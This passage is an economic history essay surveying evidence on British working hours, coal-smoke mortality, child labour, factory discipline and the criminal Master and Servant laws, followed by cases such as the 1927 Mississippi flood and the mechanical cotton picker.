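Averaged over the whole year, the working week rose from 49 hours to 64. The margin of error is wide because few witnesses cover 1830, and the true increase could be anywhere from 138 to 1,422 hours a year. Voth's text gives 23 per cent as the most likely increase, although the hours in the table imply 30 per cent and his calculations by sector give about 20. The estimates apply only to men. Courts may also have preferred witnesses who had been at work, which would make every figure too high but would not by itself produce a rise.

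Power-driven machines were probably not the main cause of the increase in working time. Almost all of it came before 1800, when few people worked in factories, and it was about as large in London as in the North. According to Oxford University Press, which published Voth's book on the subject, people stopped observing Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off, and lost many religious and political holidays, but the working day did not get longer.

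However, Saint Monday did not die out everywhere. E. P. Thompson's *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism* quotes a complaint from the Napoleonic Wars that Londoners still kept it "religiously" and often added a Saint Tuesday. In Sheffield, even the steel mills observed it in 1874 and used the day to repair their machinery. A complaint cannot show how many people took the day off, so Voth's averages are better evidence for London, but they are of little use for towns outside his two regions.

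People may have worked more because they wanted to. The historian Jan de Vries argues that new consumer goods made money more attractive than free time, and Humphries and Weisdorf think their evidence of a longer working year supports him. They also mention bleaker possible explanations, such as changes in the law and workers having more dependants to feed.

The answer affects how much the lost leisure was worth. Consumption per head grew by 0.38 per cent a year between 1760 and 1831, or about 30 per cent overall. Voth subtracted the value of the lost free time, valuing each hour at what an hour of work earned. That left growth of 0.04 or 0.05 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over the whole period. This method probably overstates the loss for a man who had been idle because he could find no work, since he would gladly have given up those hours.

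Factories did keep longer hours than the average. Henry Houldsworth, a cotton manufacturer, enforced a 75-hour week in his Scottish mills by 1816.

### Smoke, crowded towns and height

Towns were much deadlier than the countryside. The economic historian Walker Hanlon found that death rates across 580 districts of England and Wales in the 1850s rose with population density, even after he adjusted for age. Most historians had blamed infectious disease, dirty water and bad food.

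Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, tried to find out how much of the difference came from smoke. Nobody had measured air pollution at the time, so they estimated it by multiplying the number of people in each industry in each district in 1851 by the coal that industry used per worker. Where coal use was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between districts, 6 to 8 per cent more infants died.

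Districts that burned more coal might also have been poorer or had more dangerous jobs. Beach and Hanlon therefore compared places just downwind of the big coal-burning areas with similar places just upwind. More people died downwind, which is good evidence that the smoke itself was killing them. The Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018) reports that industrial smoke shortened life expectancy by more than 5 per cent in the worst places, such as Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham. If people there would otherwise have lived 36 years on average, they lost almost two years.

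Industrial smoke accounted for about a third of the higher death rate in towns. It came from steam engines and furnaces, so the new technology directly caused those deaths, many of them among people who never worked in a mill. The other two-thirds must have come mainly from crowding, bad water and poverty. Towns had been unhealthy long before steam-powered factories, and cleaner water depended more on councils and taxes than on machinery. But factories also drew people into the towns, so they were partly responsible for the crowding.

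Height is another measure of health, because illness, hunger and hard work in childhood can all stunt growth. Historians who have studied the heights of British soldiers disagree about whether men became taller or shorter in the early industrial decades, partly because the peacetime army took volunteers. When civilian jobs paid better, taller and healthier men had less reason to enlist, so recruits could get shorter even if the population did not. Even if men did become shorter, height alone could not show whether smoke, food, disease or work was responsible.

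This is less of a problem for the First World War, when the army took men from a much wider range of backgrounds. The Economics Observatory describes a study of soldiers born in the 1890s which found that coal pollution had harmed their development as children. This is useful evidence about pollution, but it comes from sixty years after the period for which wages are most disputed.

The Economics Observatory also reports an opposing view from the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson, who calculated in 1981 that the harm from dirty towns was trivial. He argued that people kept moving to them without demanding much extra pay. Humphries and Weisdorf cite an estimate that town wages were 25 per cent higher but that higher rents and prices cancelled out the gain. By Williamson's reasoning, this would mean that migrants did not mind the smoke much. But they may have had no work at home, or not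 have known what the smoke would do to them, and their children did not choose to move.

Smoke did eventually put people or employers off cities. Hanlon (2020), in *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, found that industrial coal use substantially slowed the growth of British cities between 1851 and 1911. He also calculated that more people would have lived in cities by 1911 if industry had burned coal more efficiently, by a plausible amount, so reducing smoke would not have required reducing industry.

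### Child labour

Robert Collyer, born in 1823, was one of many children aged seven or eight who stood at the spinning frames in a textile mill. They worked 13 hours a day for five days and 11 on Saturday, a total of 76 hours a week. His memoir is one of more than 600 that Jane Humphries used in *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* to study when and why children worked. After allowing for differences in family and local economy, she found that children started work youngest between the 1800s and the 1830s. For boys born during the Industrial Revolution, the average starting age fell below ten.

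Historians have long disagreed about whether factories increased child labour or merely took it over from farms and cottages. Peter Kirby argues that most working children never worked in large factories or mines, and that employment below the age of ten was never widespread. Humphries agrees that most worked outside large factories and mines. Farms, small workshops and domestic service employed huge numbers of children throughout the period.

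But she also finds a real increase in child labour, with several causes. In a summary for VoxEU, she writes that textile machines created new jobs for children, such as joining broken threads, and that mill owners then multiplied these jobs. In coal mining, methods hardly changed, but greater output required more children to move coal and open ventilation doors. Elsewhere, employers divided work such as shoemaking into steps simple enough for a child.

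Factory machines also increased child labour in the homes of hand workers. When factory competition pushed down the price of handmade goods, these workers put their wives and children to work to make up the loss. A weaver's child might have worked at a handloom, for example, because power looms in another town had lowered the price of her family's cloth.

In 1833 children and teenagers up to 18 made up between a third and two-thirds of the workers in many textile mills. Some were forced to work. Samuel Greg built Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1784 on a river with few people nearby, and brought in children from parish workhouses around the country. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) reports that he housed, clothed and fed them but paid them no wages. Parish officials had bound these children to him, and the mill continued the practice on a small scale until 1847.

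Most other children worked because their families needed the money. Even a young child could earn 10 to 20 per cent of a man's wage, and a teenage boy could earn more than his mother. Many fathers had died, gone to war or left. The economist Clark Nardinelli argues that families who could have kept their children at home but sent them to work must have preferred it.

Humphries replies that each family's choice can be sensible while the result is bad for all of them. If children compete with adults for work, they push adult wages down, so parents need their children's earnings even more. If only one family withdraws its child, it loses the child's pay, but if all families did so at once, employers might have to pay adults more. Children who missed school and training also grew up less productive, which made it harder to support their own children.

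Few working people wrote memoirs, and those who did may have been unusually successful or have misremembered their childhoods. But memoirs are more reliable on a man's first job than on most things, and Humphries considers the writers' families broadly representative. The historian Emma Griffin read a similar set of memoirs and saw the period more hopefully, as one of opportunity.

Those 600 memoirs were also all by men. *History from Underneath* (Humphries, 2019) later gathered evidence on 227 women and girls. Their accounts likewise describe fathers who could not earn enough, but girls faced more sexual harassment than boys, which limited the jobs they could take.

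The census is a poor substitute for memoirs. A study by You and Tertzakian matched children named in the records of Quarry Bank and another group of cotton mills to their entries in the 1851 census. The census had failed to record a third of them as factory workers. Historians who relied on it would therefore overestimate the decline of child labour in factories.

### How factories enforced the clock

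Before the factories, many industrial workers set their own hours. A clothier gave a weaver yarn and a day by which to return the cloth. Weavers joked that the loom went to a slow chant of "Plen-ty of Time" on Monday and a much more anxious one by Thursday. Even in large workshops, people could come and go. In the 1840s an owner might rent out a knitting frame worth 120 shillings for a shilling a week, so it made little difference to him how much the knitter produced.

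In a powered mill, one water wheel or steam engine turned shafts that drove all the machines, so everyone had to start and stop together. The engine's speed also set the pace of work, because workers had to mend threads as fast as they broke. Edmund Ashworth, a cotton manufacturer whom Marx quotes, explained why owners cared about attendance. He said that a labourer who puts down his spade leaves eighteen pence of equipment idle, but a worker who leaves the mill idles capital that cost £100,000. He was exaggerating, since one absent worker did not stop the whole mill.

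Owners used fines to make people keep to the engine's hours. Someone five minutes late might lose two hours' pay or find the gate locked. In the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills in Belfast locked out latecomers even when those workers were paid by the piece rather than by the hour. Between 1805 and 1813 one cotton mill also fined people for looking out of the window, dancing, sending out for ale and "terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face".

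Overseers watched for all this and kept the time, and some cheated. A witness from Dundee said that managers put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry a watch. At another mill, the master confiscated the watch of a man who had told the others the time.

Employers could impose this kind of discipline without engines. Around 1700 the ironmaster Ambrose Crowley wrote a code of more than 100,000 words for his workers. A monitor recorded their arrival and departure to the minute and deducted time for smoking, singing, arguing and reading the news. Only the monitor's clock counted, and a warden had to keep it locked up. But discipline was easier to maintain with machinery. Josiah Wedgwood tried hard to impose regular hours on his potters, who worked mostly by hand, and they returned to many of their old habits once he was gone.

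### Whether workers chose discipline

Thompson saw this as a loss of freedom that employers forced on working people with the help of schools, preachers and the law. Someone who works to a task stops when it is done and mixes work with talk and family life. An employer who buys a worker's hours wants none of them wasted. Thompson wrote that time under the new system "is not passed but spent". The first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. By then workers had accepted their employers' way of counting time and were bargaining on those terms.

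He acknowledged that the old ways were hard. In the Potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, skilled men who controlled their own hours spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking. The women and children who assisted them had very little say over when they worked, and then had to work 14 to 16 hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday.

Gregory Clark, whose optimistic wage estimates have been influential, offers a rival explanation. In *Factory Discipline*, Clark (2003) asks why strict mills drove out relaxed ones when workers disliked discipline and could choose among many employers. The parish of Manchester alone had 182 cotton mills in 1838.

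The usual explanation for factory discipline, that machines required people to work at the same time, does not fit the costs. Clark imagined a weaving mill that opens for 13.2 hours a day instead of 11 and lets workers come and go, provided they finish a fixed amount of work each week. The extra coal, supervision and stocks of half-finished cloth would cost only about 3 per cent of the wage bill. Real factories paid 17 per cent more for each unit of work than people earned at home for the same kind of work, so saving 3 per cent cannot have been the reason for discipline.

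Clark argues that owners gained because people worked more. Factory workers earned about 60 per cent more a week than people using the same techniques at home or in workshops. Dividing weekly pay by the rate per unit gives the amount of work:

1.60 / 1.17 = 1.37

So they did roughly a third more work, which was very profitable where machines were expensive because each machine then produced more. Evidence from the potteries supports his argument. An article there could pass through 29 steps, which should have made coordination essential, but the equipment was cheap and potters kept their freedom into the twentieth century.

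It is less obvious why workers needed an overseer to earn more, when they could have worked longer at home for piece rates. Clark (1994) compares them to dieters. Starting five minutes late barely changes the week's pay, and neither does waiting another five, so a person who wants to earn more by Saturday keeps putting off the work. Clark concluded that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder".

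His evidence that discipline made people work harder is strong. In one later experiment, eight workers on piece rates produced 7.6 per cent more on days when their employer made them keep silent, though they hated those days. The evidence that workers wanted to be disciplined is much weaker. Higher pay shows that enough people would accept mill work, but many of them came from hand trades where earnings were collapsing. Competition among 182 mills also could not help someone who wanted shorter hours if no mill offered them.

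Children, who were a large part of the workforce, did not usually make the choice themselves. The altered clocks are also hard to fit into Clark's account, because a worker who had hired an employer to keep him at his loom for twelve hours would not have wanted the employer to lie about the time. The ten-hour movement suggests that many workers wanted shorter hours, even if some were glad of the extra pay.

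Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Thompson that workers lost autonomy, and add that the state made this possible by preventing them from bargaining collectively. The law could also punish some workers for leaving a job, which gave employers a power over them that Clark's account of a competitive market leaves out.

### Similar machines under different laws

Parliament could shorten working hours without any change in the machines. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. It limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week in most mills and those under eighteen to 69, and appointed inspectors to check that mills complied. Collyer's 76-hour week became illegal for anyone under eighteen. In 1844 another act lowered the minimum age to eight, but it generally limited children under thirteen to six and a half hours of work a day, with three hours of school.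 The act of 1847 gave women and teenagers a ten-hour day.

The legal limits on women's and children's hours did not apply to men. But because one engine drove the whole mill, it often made little sense to keep it running for the men after everyone else had gone home. Some owners kept their mills running longer by rotating women and children in shifts, until Parliament fixed their hours more tightly in the early 1850s.

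The mills survived these laws, so the 13-hour day had not been technically necessary. It had been profitable because a long day spread the cost of the machinery over more cloth. Evidence that Marx collected on spindle speeds suggests that workers lost part of what they gained in rest because the machines ran faster.

How much the Acts reduced child labour is uncertain. You and Tertzakian argue that neither the early Acts nor new technology reduced it quickly, and that children remained valuable to the mills until at least the middle of the century. Kirby and Nardinelli credit the eventual decline more to changes in production than to the Acts, and Nardinelli also credits rising wages for men. Humphries thinks historians have been too sceptical of the Acts, because the memoirs she studied describe many boys whom inspectors or employers sent home for being under age. Some were upset that they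 could no longer help their families, while others thought the law had saved them from physical collapse. Collyer called it "a fine breathing space".

These findings are compatible, because a law can shorten children's working day without ending their employment. The age certificates and school attendance records that You and Tertzakian used exist because the Acts required mills to keep them, so the rules had some effect at those mills at least. But both firms were unusually large, and the owners of small, remote mills may have found it easier to ignore inspectors.

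National working hours fell only a little. An estimate from wage books puts the working year at 3,185 hours in 1856, about 5 per cent below Voth's figure for 1830. The fall may not be real, because the two figures come from different kinds of records and Voth's has a wide margin of error. The Acts could not have greatly affected the average, because they applied only to textile mills. Parliament did not extend them until 1864 to the Potteries, where children had worked 16-hour days with hardly any powered machinery.

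## Criminal punishment for British workers who left their jobs

While Parliament was shortening the factory day, it kept the Master and Servant laws, which made it a crime for most manual workers to leave a job before their contract ended. "Servants" included miners, mill hands, shoemakers and farm workers, but not clerks or managers. An employer who broke the same contract committed no crime, and the worker could only sue him.

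The first of these laws dated from the Black Death, when Parliament tried to stop scarce labourers from asking for higher pay. The laws became harsher as Britain industrialised. *The Persistent Servant*, a chapter by the historian Alessandro Stanziani, counts ten acts between 1720 and 1792 that introduced or lengthened prison terms for leaving work or misbehaving. Handloom weavers were free to give up their trade, but employers could have home workers punished for keeping materials too long. The Master and Servant Act of 1823 covered nearly all manual workers and allowed up to three months' hard labour, which could mean walking a treadmill. By then France had stopped treating a worker's breach of contract as a crime.

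### From complaint to forced return

A case usually began when an employer complained to a magistrate. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2011) cites the legal historian Robert Steinfeld on what happened next. Constables arrested the worker and brought him before the magistrate, who threatened to imprison him unless he returned to his employer. The worker usually agreed. The employer had to appear only once and pay fees of at most 40 shillings.

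Workers had little chance of defending themselves. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Richard Assheton Cross, told the Commons in 1875 that before 1867 a single magistrate could hear a case in his own house. The magistrate could have the worker arrested without a summons and held in prison until the hearing. The worker could not testify in his own defence, although an employer sued by a worker could. A potters' newspaper complained in 1844 that nearly every magistrate on the bench was a manufacturer. In all seven surviving sets of records on how often employers won, they won at least 70 per cent of their cases.

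A spoken agreement was binding for up to a year, so a worker could fall under the law without signing anything. Contracts ran from two weeks to a year or more.

In *Web Appendix to “Coercive Contract Enforcement”*, Naidu and Yuchtman found that about 10 per cent of prosecutions between 1858 and 1875 ended in prison or whipping, and about 20 per cent in a fine. In most of the rest, the worker went back or paid a small sum in compensation. These figures understate how harsh the law was, because many of those who went back did so to avoid prison.

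In 1867 Parliament made fines the standard punishment, required a public hearing before two magistrates and let workers testify. But magistrates could still order people back to work and imprison those who refused. In 1871 a man who made fire-irons agreed to work for one firm for five years. He left, and in May 1873 magistrates made him pay £11 8s in compensation. He stayed away, so in July they ordered him back, and he served three months in prison for refusing. He still didn't return after his release, and in November they ordered him to pay a further £11 14s. A higher court ruled in 1874 that the November order was lawful, because neither the earlier compensation nor the prison term had ended his contract.

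Such a man had taken the job freely, but by the modern definition he was a forced labourer from the day he wanted to leave.

### Limits on unions and on the vote

The law also made it hard for workers to bargain together. Parliament banned unions in 1799, lifted the ban in 1824 and partly restored it a year later. From 1825 workers could combine to negotiate wages and hours, but picketing and many other ways of pressuring an employer were crimes. The Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions secure legal status, but Parliament passed it alongside another act under which, as a later legal textbook put it, "practically anything done in pursuance of a strike was still criminal". Strikers who walked out before their contracts expired also risked prosecution under Master and Servant law.

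Lord Robert Montagu, an MP who sympathised with the unions, thought the ban on picketing absurd. Hansard records him asking the Commons in 1875 how a picket differed from a party whip, who stood at the door of the chamber and told members how their party was voting.

Few working men could vote for MPs who opposed these laws. The Reform Act of 1832 left most of them without the vote, and large numbers in the towns gained it only in 1867. They did have some influence before then. In 1844 Parliament dropped a bill that would have extended Master and Servant law, after workers held dozens of protest meetings and sent petitions.

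### More prosecutions when business was good

Employers used the law heavily in its last decades. Between 1858 and 1875 they brought more than 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales. In 1875 the courts dealt with 14,353 Master and Servant cases, compared with 11,986 thefts of goods worth less than five shillings.

Nationally, prosecutions rose when unemployment fell. This suggests that employers turned to the courts when workers could easily find better jobs, but many other things change in a boom. Naidu and Yuchtman therefore looked for changes in the demand for labour that affected some places more than others. They used the prices of coal and pig iron, and the price of cotton cloth relative to raw cotton. When the price of coal rises, each miner's output is worth more, so mine owners want more miners, but the demand for labour in a farming county changes little. They compared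 prosecutions in 219 districts, year by year, to see whether a rise in an industry's prices increased prosecutions most in the districts where that industry was located.

They did in all three industries. The table shows the estimated effect of a 25 per cent price rise. The second column comes from the district figures, in which the average district had 48 prosecutions a year. The third uses the study's county estimates, which measure proportional changes.

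| Industry | Extra prosecutions per district per year | Rise in prosecutions per head |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles, in the county with the most textile workers | 10 | 11% |
| Iron | 16 | 7% |
| Coal | 7 | 6% |

Compared with the average of 48, the extra prosecutions look like increases of about 21, 33 and 14 per cent. The proportional estimates are considerably smaller, probably because industrial districts already had far more prosecutions than the average district. They are also less certain, and the coal estimate could be due to chance.

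Prosecutions for vagrancy and begging, which the police brought, did not rise in good times, which suggests that magistrates and police had not simply become stricter. The results also held when Naidu and Yuchtman left out the boom after 1871, when unions were growing fast. Prosecutions of workers rose more in the countryside, but they also rose in towns, where workers had more employers to choose from.

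Naidu and Yuchtman classified several hundred of these cases, from 60 districts between 1867 and 1874. In the median district, about 70 per cent of the cases were against workers who had left early. In most districts, none of the cases concerned strikes.

When coal prices rose, a mine owner would normally have had to pay his men more to keep them. Under the law, he could keep some of them more cheaply by threatening to prosecute those who left. A witness from the Potteries told a parliamentary committee in 1866 that a shortage of workers had made labour more valuable, and that many men could have got better terms elsewhere if yearly contracts had not held them. This fits the theory that higher demand for labour can lead employers to use more force, here in the leading industries of the world's first industrial economy. The study measures the effect of prices, but a machine that increased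 the demand for workers would have given employers the same reason to prosecute.

### Wages after 1875

Parliament ended criminal punishment for ordinary breach of contract in 1875. If the law had been holding wages down, repeal should have raised them most in the counties that had used it most. Naidu and Yuchtman tested this with county wages from 1851 to 1905. After repeal, wages rose by about 1 to 1.5 per cent more in counties where prosecutions per head had been one standard deviation higher. When they also adjusted for the previous year's wage, they estimated an immediate effect of only 0.2 to 0.35 per cent, though it would build up in later years.

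These effects are small, but they reflect only the difference between counties. If repeal also raised wages in counties with few prosecutions, because workers there had feared the law too, the comparison does not include that gain.

Wages also began to follow prices more closely. After 1875, a 10 per cent rise in the price of coal raised wages in coal counties by about 1 per cent, compared with almost no effect before. The result for textiles is similar but weaker. Iron fits the pattern only after an adjustment for the price of steel, which was replacing iron at the time. Without that adjustment, higher iron prices appear to lower wages.

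The timing suggests that repeal mattered, since wages in the high-prosecution counties were not unusually high in any five-year period before 1876. But unions were also growing. The Durham Miners' Association went from 1,899 members in 1870 to 38,000 in 1875. Naidu and Yuchtman adjusted for union membership, but only with the records of one engineering union, and they acknowledge that another change in the same years could have contributed.

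### What the robustness report found

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, later examined the evidence in *Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024). The researchers reproduced all the statistical tables and then varied the methods. The results held in 50 per cent of these checks. The test statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, were on average 74 per cent of their original size.

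Two changes weakened the results most. One was measuring the rise in Master and Servant prosecutions against the rise in other prosecutions. If booms brought more court cases of every kind, employers' need for workers would explain less of the increase. The other was comparing districts only with others in the same region and year, which guards against mistaking a general change in the North, for example, for an effect of coal prices. This may also remove some of the real effect, because coal, iron and textiles were each concentrated in a few regions.

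The study did about as well as others from the *American Economic Review*, which published it. *The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, checked 17 of the journal's articles. On average, results held in 46 per cent of checks, and scores were 63 per cent as large as the originals. Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025) quotes a later version, revised after experts reviewed the checks, which puts these averages at 51 and 70 per cent. The link between demand and prosecutions is therefore plausible but less certain than the original tables suggest. The huge number of prosecutions by employers is not in doubt, because it comes straight from the court statistics.

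### Whether workers traded freedom for steadier pay

Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the law could benefit workers, because it let them make a promise to stay that employers could rely on, in return for protection against bad years.

Suppose a miner could earn 20 shillings a week in bad years and 40 in good ones, and that the two are equally common. He would average 30 shillings, but he might prefer a steady 27. His employer would gain too, paying 7 shillings more than the going rate in bad years but 13 less in good ones. In a good year, however, the miner would want to leave for 40 shillings, and an employer who expected this would not offer the steady wage. The threat of prison makes the steady wage possible by keeping the miner from leaving.

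Under this explanation, average pay also rises after repeal, from 27 shillings to 30 in the example, because workers no longer give up part of their wage for security. The rise in wages after 1875 therefore does not show that workers became better off. In Naidu and Yuchtman's model, repeal leaves workers no better off and possibly worse off, apart from any benefit they got from stronger unions.

Some workers wanted long contracts. When mine owners replaced yearly contracts with monthly ones during a dispute in 1844, the miners asked for six-month contracts. Durham miners asked for yearly contracts again in the boom of 1854. But miners who wanted a year's secure employment did not necessarily want to face prison for leaving early. Under the law, long contracts carried that penalty, and only for the worker. Employers kept to their side of the contract mainly because of their reputation and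 the threat of a civil suit. Workers brought only about 3 per cent of the cases in an official report of 1874.

The unions' campaign against the law is harder to reconcile with the benign explanation, since workers would have had little reason to fight a law that mainly helped them get steady pay. The Trades Union Congress' *Imprisonment for breach of contract; or, The Master and Servant Act*, from about 1874, was the first in its series of tracts for trade unionists. In the 1874 election, candidates from both parties promised repeal to win over working men, many of whom had gained the vote only in 1867.

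Naidu and Yuchtman reply that workers needed the security less by then, because they could save more, and unions and friendly societies helped them when they were ill. They add that unions opposed the law because employers could use it against strikers. A worker who disliked long contracts could refuse to sign one, but refusing would not protect a strike. This answer is reasonable, although their own count of cases shows that employers rarely prosecuted strikers. The threat of prosecution may still have discouraged some strikes.

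In 1875 Montagu told the Commons that many miners, ironworkers, engineers, builders and shipbuilders had already given up long contracts for "minute contracts", which either side could end at once. He was warning that the government's bills would spread the practice, so he may have exaggerated how common it was. If he was even roughly right, a good many workers preferred the freedom to leave. The benign explanation probably describes some mid-century miners and ironworkers fairly well. It is much less convincing for the potters who could not take better offers, or for the forger who went to prison rather than return.

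### How Parliament repealed the law

The Conservative government elected in 1874 ended the criminal penalties in 1875, against the wishes of many employers who supported it. A royal commission had unanimously advised it to stop treating ordinary breach of contract as a crime. Robert Lowe, a former Liberal minister, supported the change. He told the Commons that forcing a man to carry out a labour contract would introduce "a principle of slavery" without precedent in English law, but magistrates had in fact been ordering workers back to their employers for generations.

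Employers could still sue a worker for damages, and a court could let him return to his job instead of paying. A few kinds of breach remained crimes. Gas and water workers, for example, could go to prison if they walked out knowing that a town would probably lose its supply. The Spectator wanted a broader criminal penalty for serious cases and complained in June 1875 that Cross had "simply run away from the difficult problem".

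## Cases in which technology did improve workers' lives

British real wages had been rising for more than thirty years by 1875, when Parliament stopped treating it as a crime to leave a job, and they kept rising until the end of the century. This rise is some of the best evidence that industrial technology can make ordinary workers much better off, though economic historians disagree about how much of the gain came from the technology.

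### British wages after about 1850

According to Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 90 per cent between 1840 and 1900, and the real wage by 123 per cent. By 1900 labour's share of national income was back at its late eighteenth-century level. The table gives average annual growth. In the table, productivity means output from a given amount of labour, capital and land.

| Years | Productivity | Output per worker | Real wage |
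|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.19% | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 0.94% | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 0.89% | 1.03% | 1.61% |

After 1860, wages grew almost twice as fast as in the previous thirty years, but productivity grew no faster. So faster invention can't explain the faster wage growth.

Allen attributes the rise in wages to the capital that Britain had saved by then. Other historians have credited cheap American grain and emigration, but wages rise in Allen's model without either, so he concludes that neither was decisive. However, the model fits the years after 1860 less well than the years before, so both may have contributed. Cheap grain would raise the consumption wage by lowering food prices, even if employers paid no more. This would still be a gain from technology, because railways and steamships brought the grain.

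Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the new tasks that came with the railways. The timing fits, since wages began to grow steadily in the 1840s. But railway building also caused a burst of investment in that decade, which supports Allen's explanation.

Slower population growth is a weaker explanation, because growth did not slow after 1860. The extension of the vote in 1867 and the legal protection of unions in 1871 came too late to have started the rise in wages, but they may have helped wages outpace output later in the century. The measured effect of the repeal of 1875 was small. Allen's model succeeds without including unions or the vote, which suggests that wages could have risen without them but doesn't show that they made no difference.

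### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In the American South, machines changed farm work much later, partly because planters had cheap labour. After emancipation, many Black families farmed a planter's land for a share of the crop. State laws barred planters from hiring each other's workers and made it illegal to be without work and housing. Planters also offered their workers some protection from white violence, which gave them a reason to stay. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies what happened when many of these workers suddenly left.

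In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In the flooded areas of the three worst-hit states, the Red Cross housed 45 per cent of the Black population in refugee camps, which local planters effectively controlled. Camp authorities forced men to work on the levees or on planters' farms. In May the National Guard caught and whipped 21 Black workers who had tried to escape from one camp. Planters could apply to have their workers sent back, but many families went to Chicago and other northern cities instead.

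Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded and unflooded counties within the same states from 1900 to 1970. During the 1920s the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and did not recover. Farmers in the flooded counties then bought more machinery than those in the unflooded ones. The difference was small in 1930, substantial by 1940 and still growing in 1970. By 1940 the value of crops per resident in the flooded counties was about 45 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

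The gap in mechanisation between flooded and other counties opened slowly and widened. If farmers had only been replacing equipment the flood destroyed, investment would have jumped straight after the flood, and other counties would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood, did not mechanise faster than counties farther away. This is good evidence that the loss of workers led farmers to mechanise, at least in the first decade or two. But it is only one case, and Yang (2024), in *Time to Accumulate*, still considers the evidence that scarce labour encourages economic development to be limited.

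Planters had not wanted this change. Tractors had been available for years, and using them instead of mules could cut the labour needed to plant and cultivate cotton by about 30 per cent. But land values in the flooded counties did not jump when farmers began to mechanise, and the profits of one of the largest plantation companies did not increase. Planters had apparently been doing at least as well with cheap labour as they did with machines.

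In the Delta, workers left before planters mechanised, and their departure gave planters a reason to do so. Hornbeck and Naidu presume that the migrants gained from being able to leave, but do not claim that the flood made the migrants better off overall. There are no county wage figures to show whether the people who stayed earned more. The economist Leah Boustan has found that southern migrants to the North earned more than they had at home, but their arrival lowered the pay of Black workers who were already there.

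### The mechanical cotton picker

Planters with tractors still needed people to pick the cotton. Pickers went through each field three or four times a season, dragging ten-foot sacks that could weigh 100 pounds when full, and the sharp bolls bloodied their hands, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a machine that pulled the cotton from the plants with wet, barbed, rotating spindles. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) found that machines picked 10 per cent of American cotton by 1951 and 90 per cent about sixteen years later.

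Western growers adopted the mechanical cotton picker first. Their fields were large, flat and dry, and a machine there could run for four times as many hours in a season. In 1949 a pound of lint cost western growers 6.9 cents to harvest by machine and 13.1 cents by hand. In the Southeast, harvesting by machine cost slightly more than harvesting by hand, at 11.1 cents against 10.7. Southern fields also had more weeds, which workers had to clear by hand until growers had good herbicides. A planter who bought a picker before then would still have needed nearly as many workers in spring, but would have had no harvest work to offer them in autumn.

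Economists disagree about whether the mechanical cotton picker pushed people out of the fields or better jobs drew them away. *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) attributed 79 per cent of the fall in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machines. *The Second Great Emancipation*, by the historian Donald Holley, put the split at 60 to 40. *Second Emancipation*, a review of Holley's book on the Social History Portal, objects that he relied on piece rates, which leave out much of what hand pickers cost a grower.

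Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, point out a difficulty for both estimates. If pickers had mostly left for better jobs, growers would have had to pay more to keep the rest, but the real piece rate for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964. In three of their four main calculations, cheaper machines account for 47 to 65 per cent of the decline in hand picking, and better pay elsewhere for no more than 4 per cent. In the fourth, which assumes that a bigger crop per acre does not increase demand for pickers, cheaper machines account for 10 per cent and better pay elsewhere for 26 per cent.

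The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the fall in pay is strong evidence that growers wanted fewer pickers. This was partly because of machines and partly because a federal programme, the Soil Bank, paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956–58 and 1964. The programme reduced hand picking by an estimated 14 per cent or more in those years. Gavin Wright suggests that better jobs drew people away in the 1940s and that growers pushed them out in the 1950s. This fits both the wartime labour shortage and the later fall in pay.

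Many people lost their living when hand picking ended. Mae Bertha Carter, a former cotton worker, remembered the arrival of mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". The federal government subsidised the research that mechanised cotton, but proposals to retrain displaced workers or help them move failed. Those who went north often arrived in segregated neighbourhoods with poor schools and housing. Others stayed in the South without work, which may partly explain the pockets of poverty that persisted there. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker.

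The machine probably helped workers more through its effect on politics. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that southern landowners had used their power in Congress to block federal welfare programmes, because workers with another source of support would have depended less on landowners. Once machines could pick the cotton, landowners no longer needed a large pool of cheap labour and stopped opposing the programmes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict this, since a machine that replaces coerced or dependent workers makes it less profitable to hold on to them.

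### Household machines

Housewives also worked long hours with their hands, but they had no employer to take the gain when a machine saved labour. A study from 1945–46 timed an American farm wife washing 38 pounds of laundry. It took her about four hours by hand and 41 minutes with an electric washer and dryer and running hot water.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that such machines nevertheless did little to shorten the housewife's week. Some replaced work that other people had done. Gas and electric stoves, for example, saved men and boys from chopping wood and carrying coal. With washing machines, many housewives took on laundry that their families had previously sent out or paid a laundress to do. Families also came to expect cleaner clothes, cleaner houses and more varied meals.

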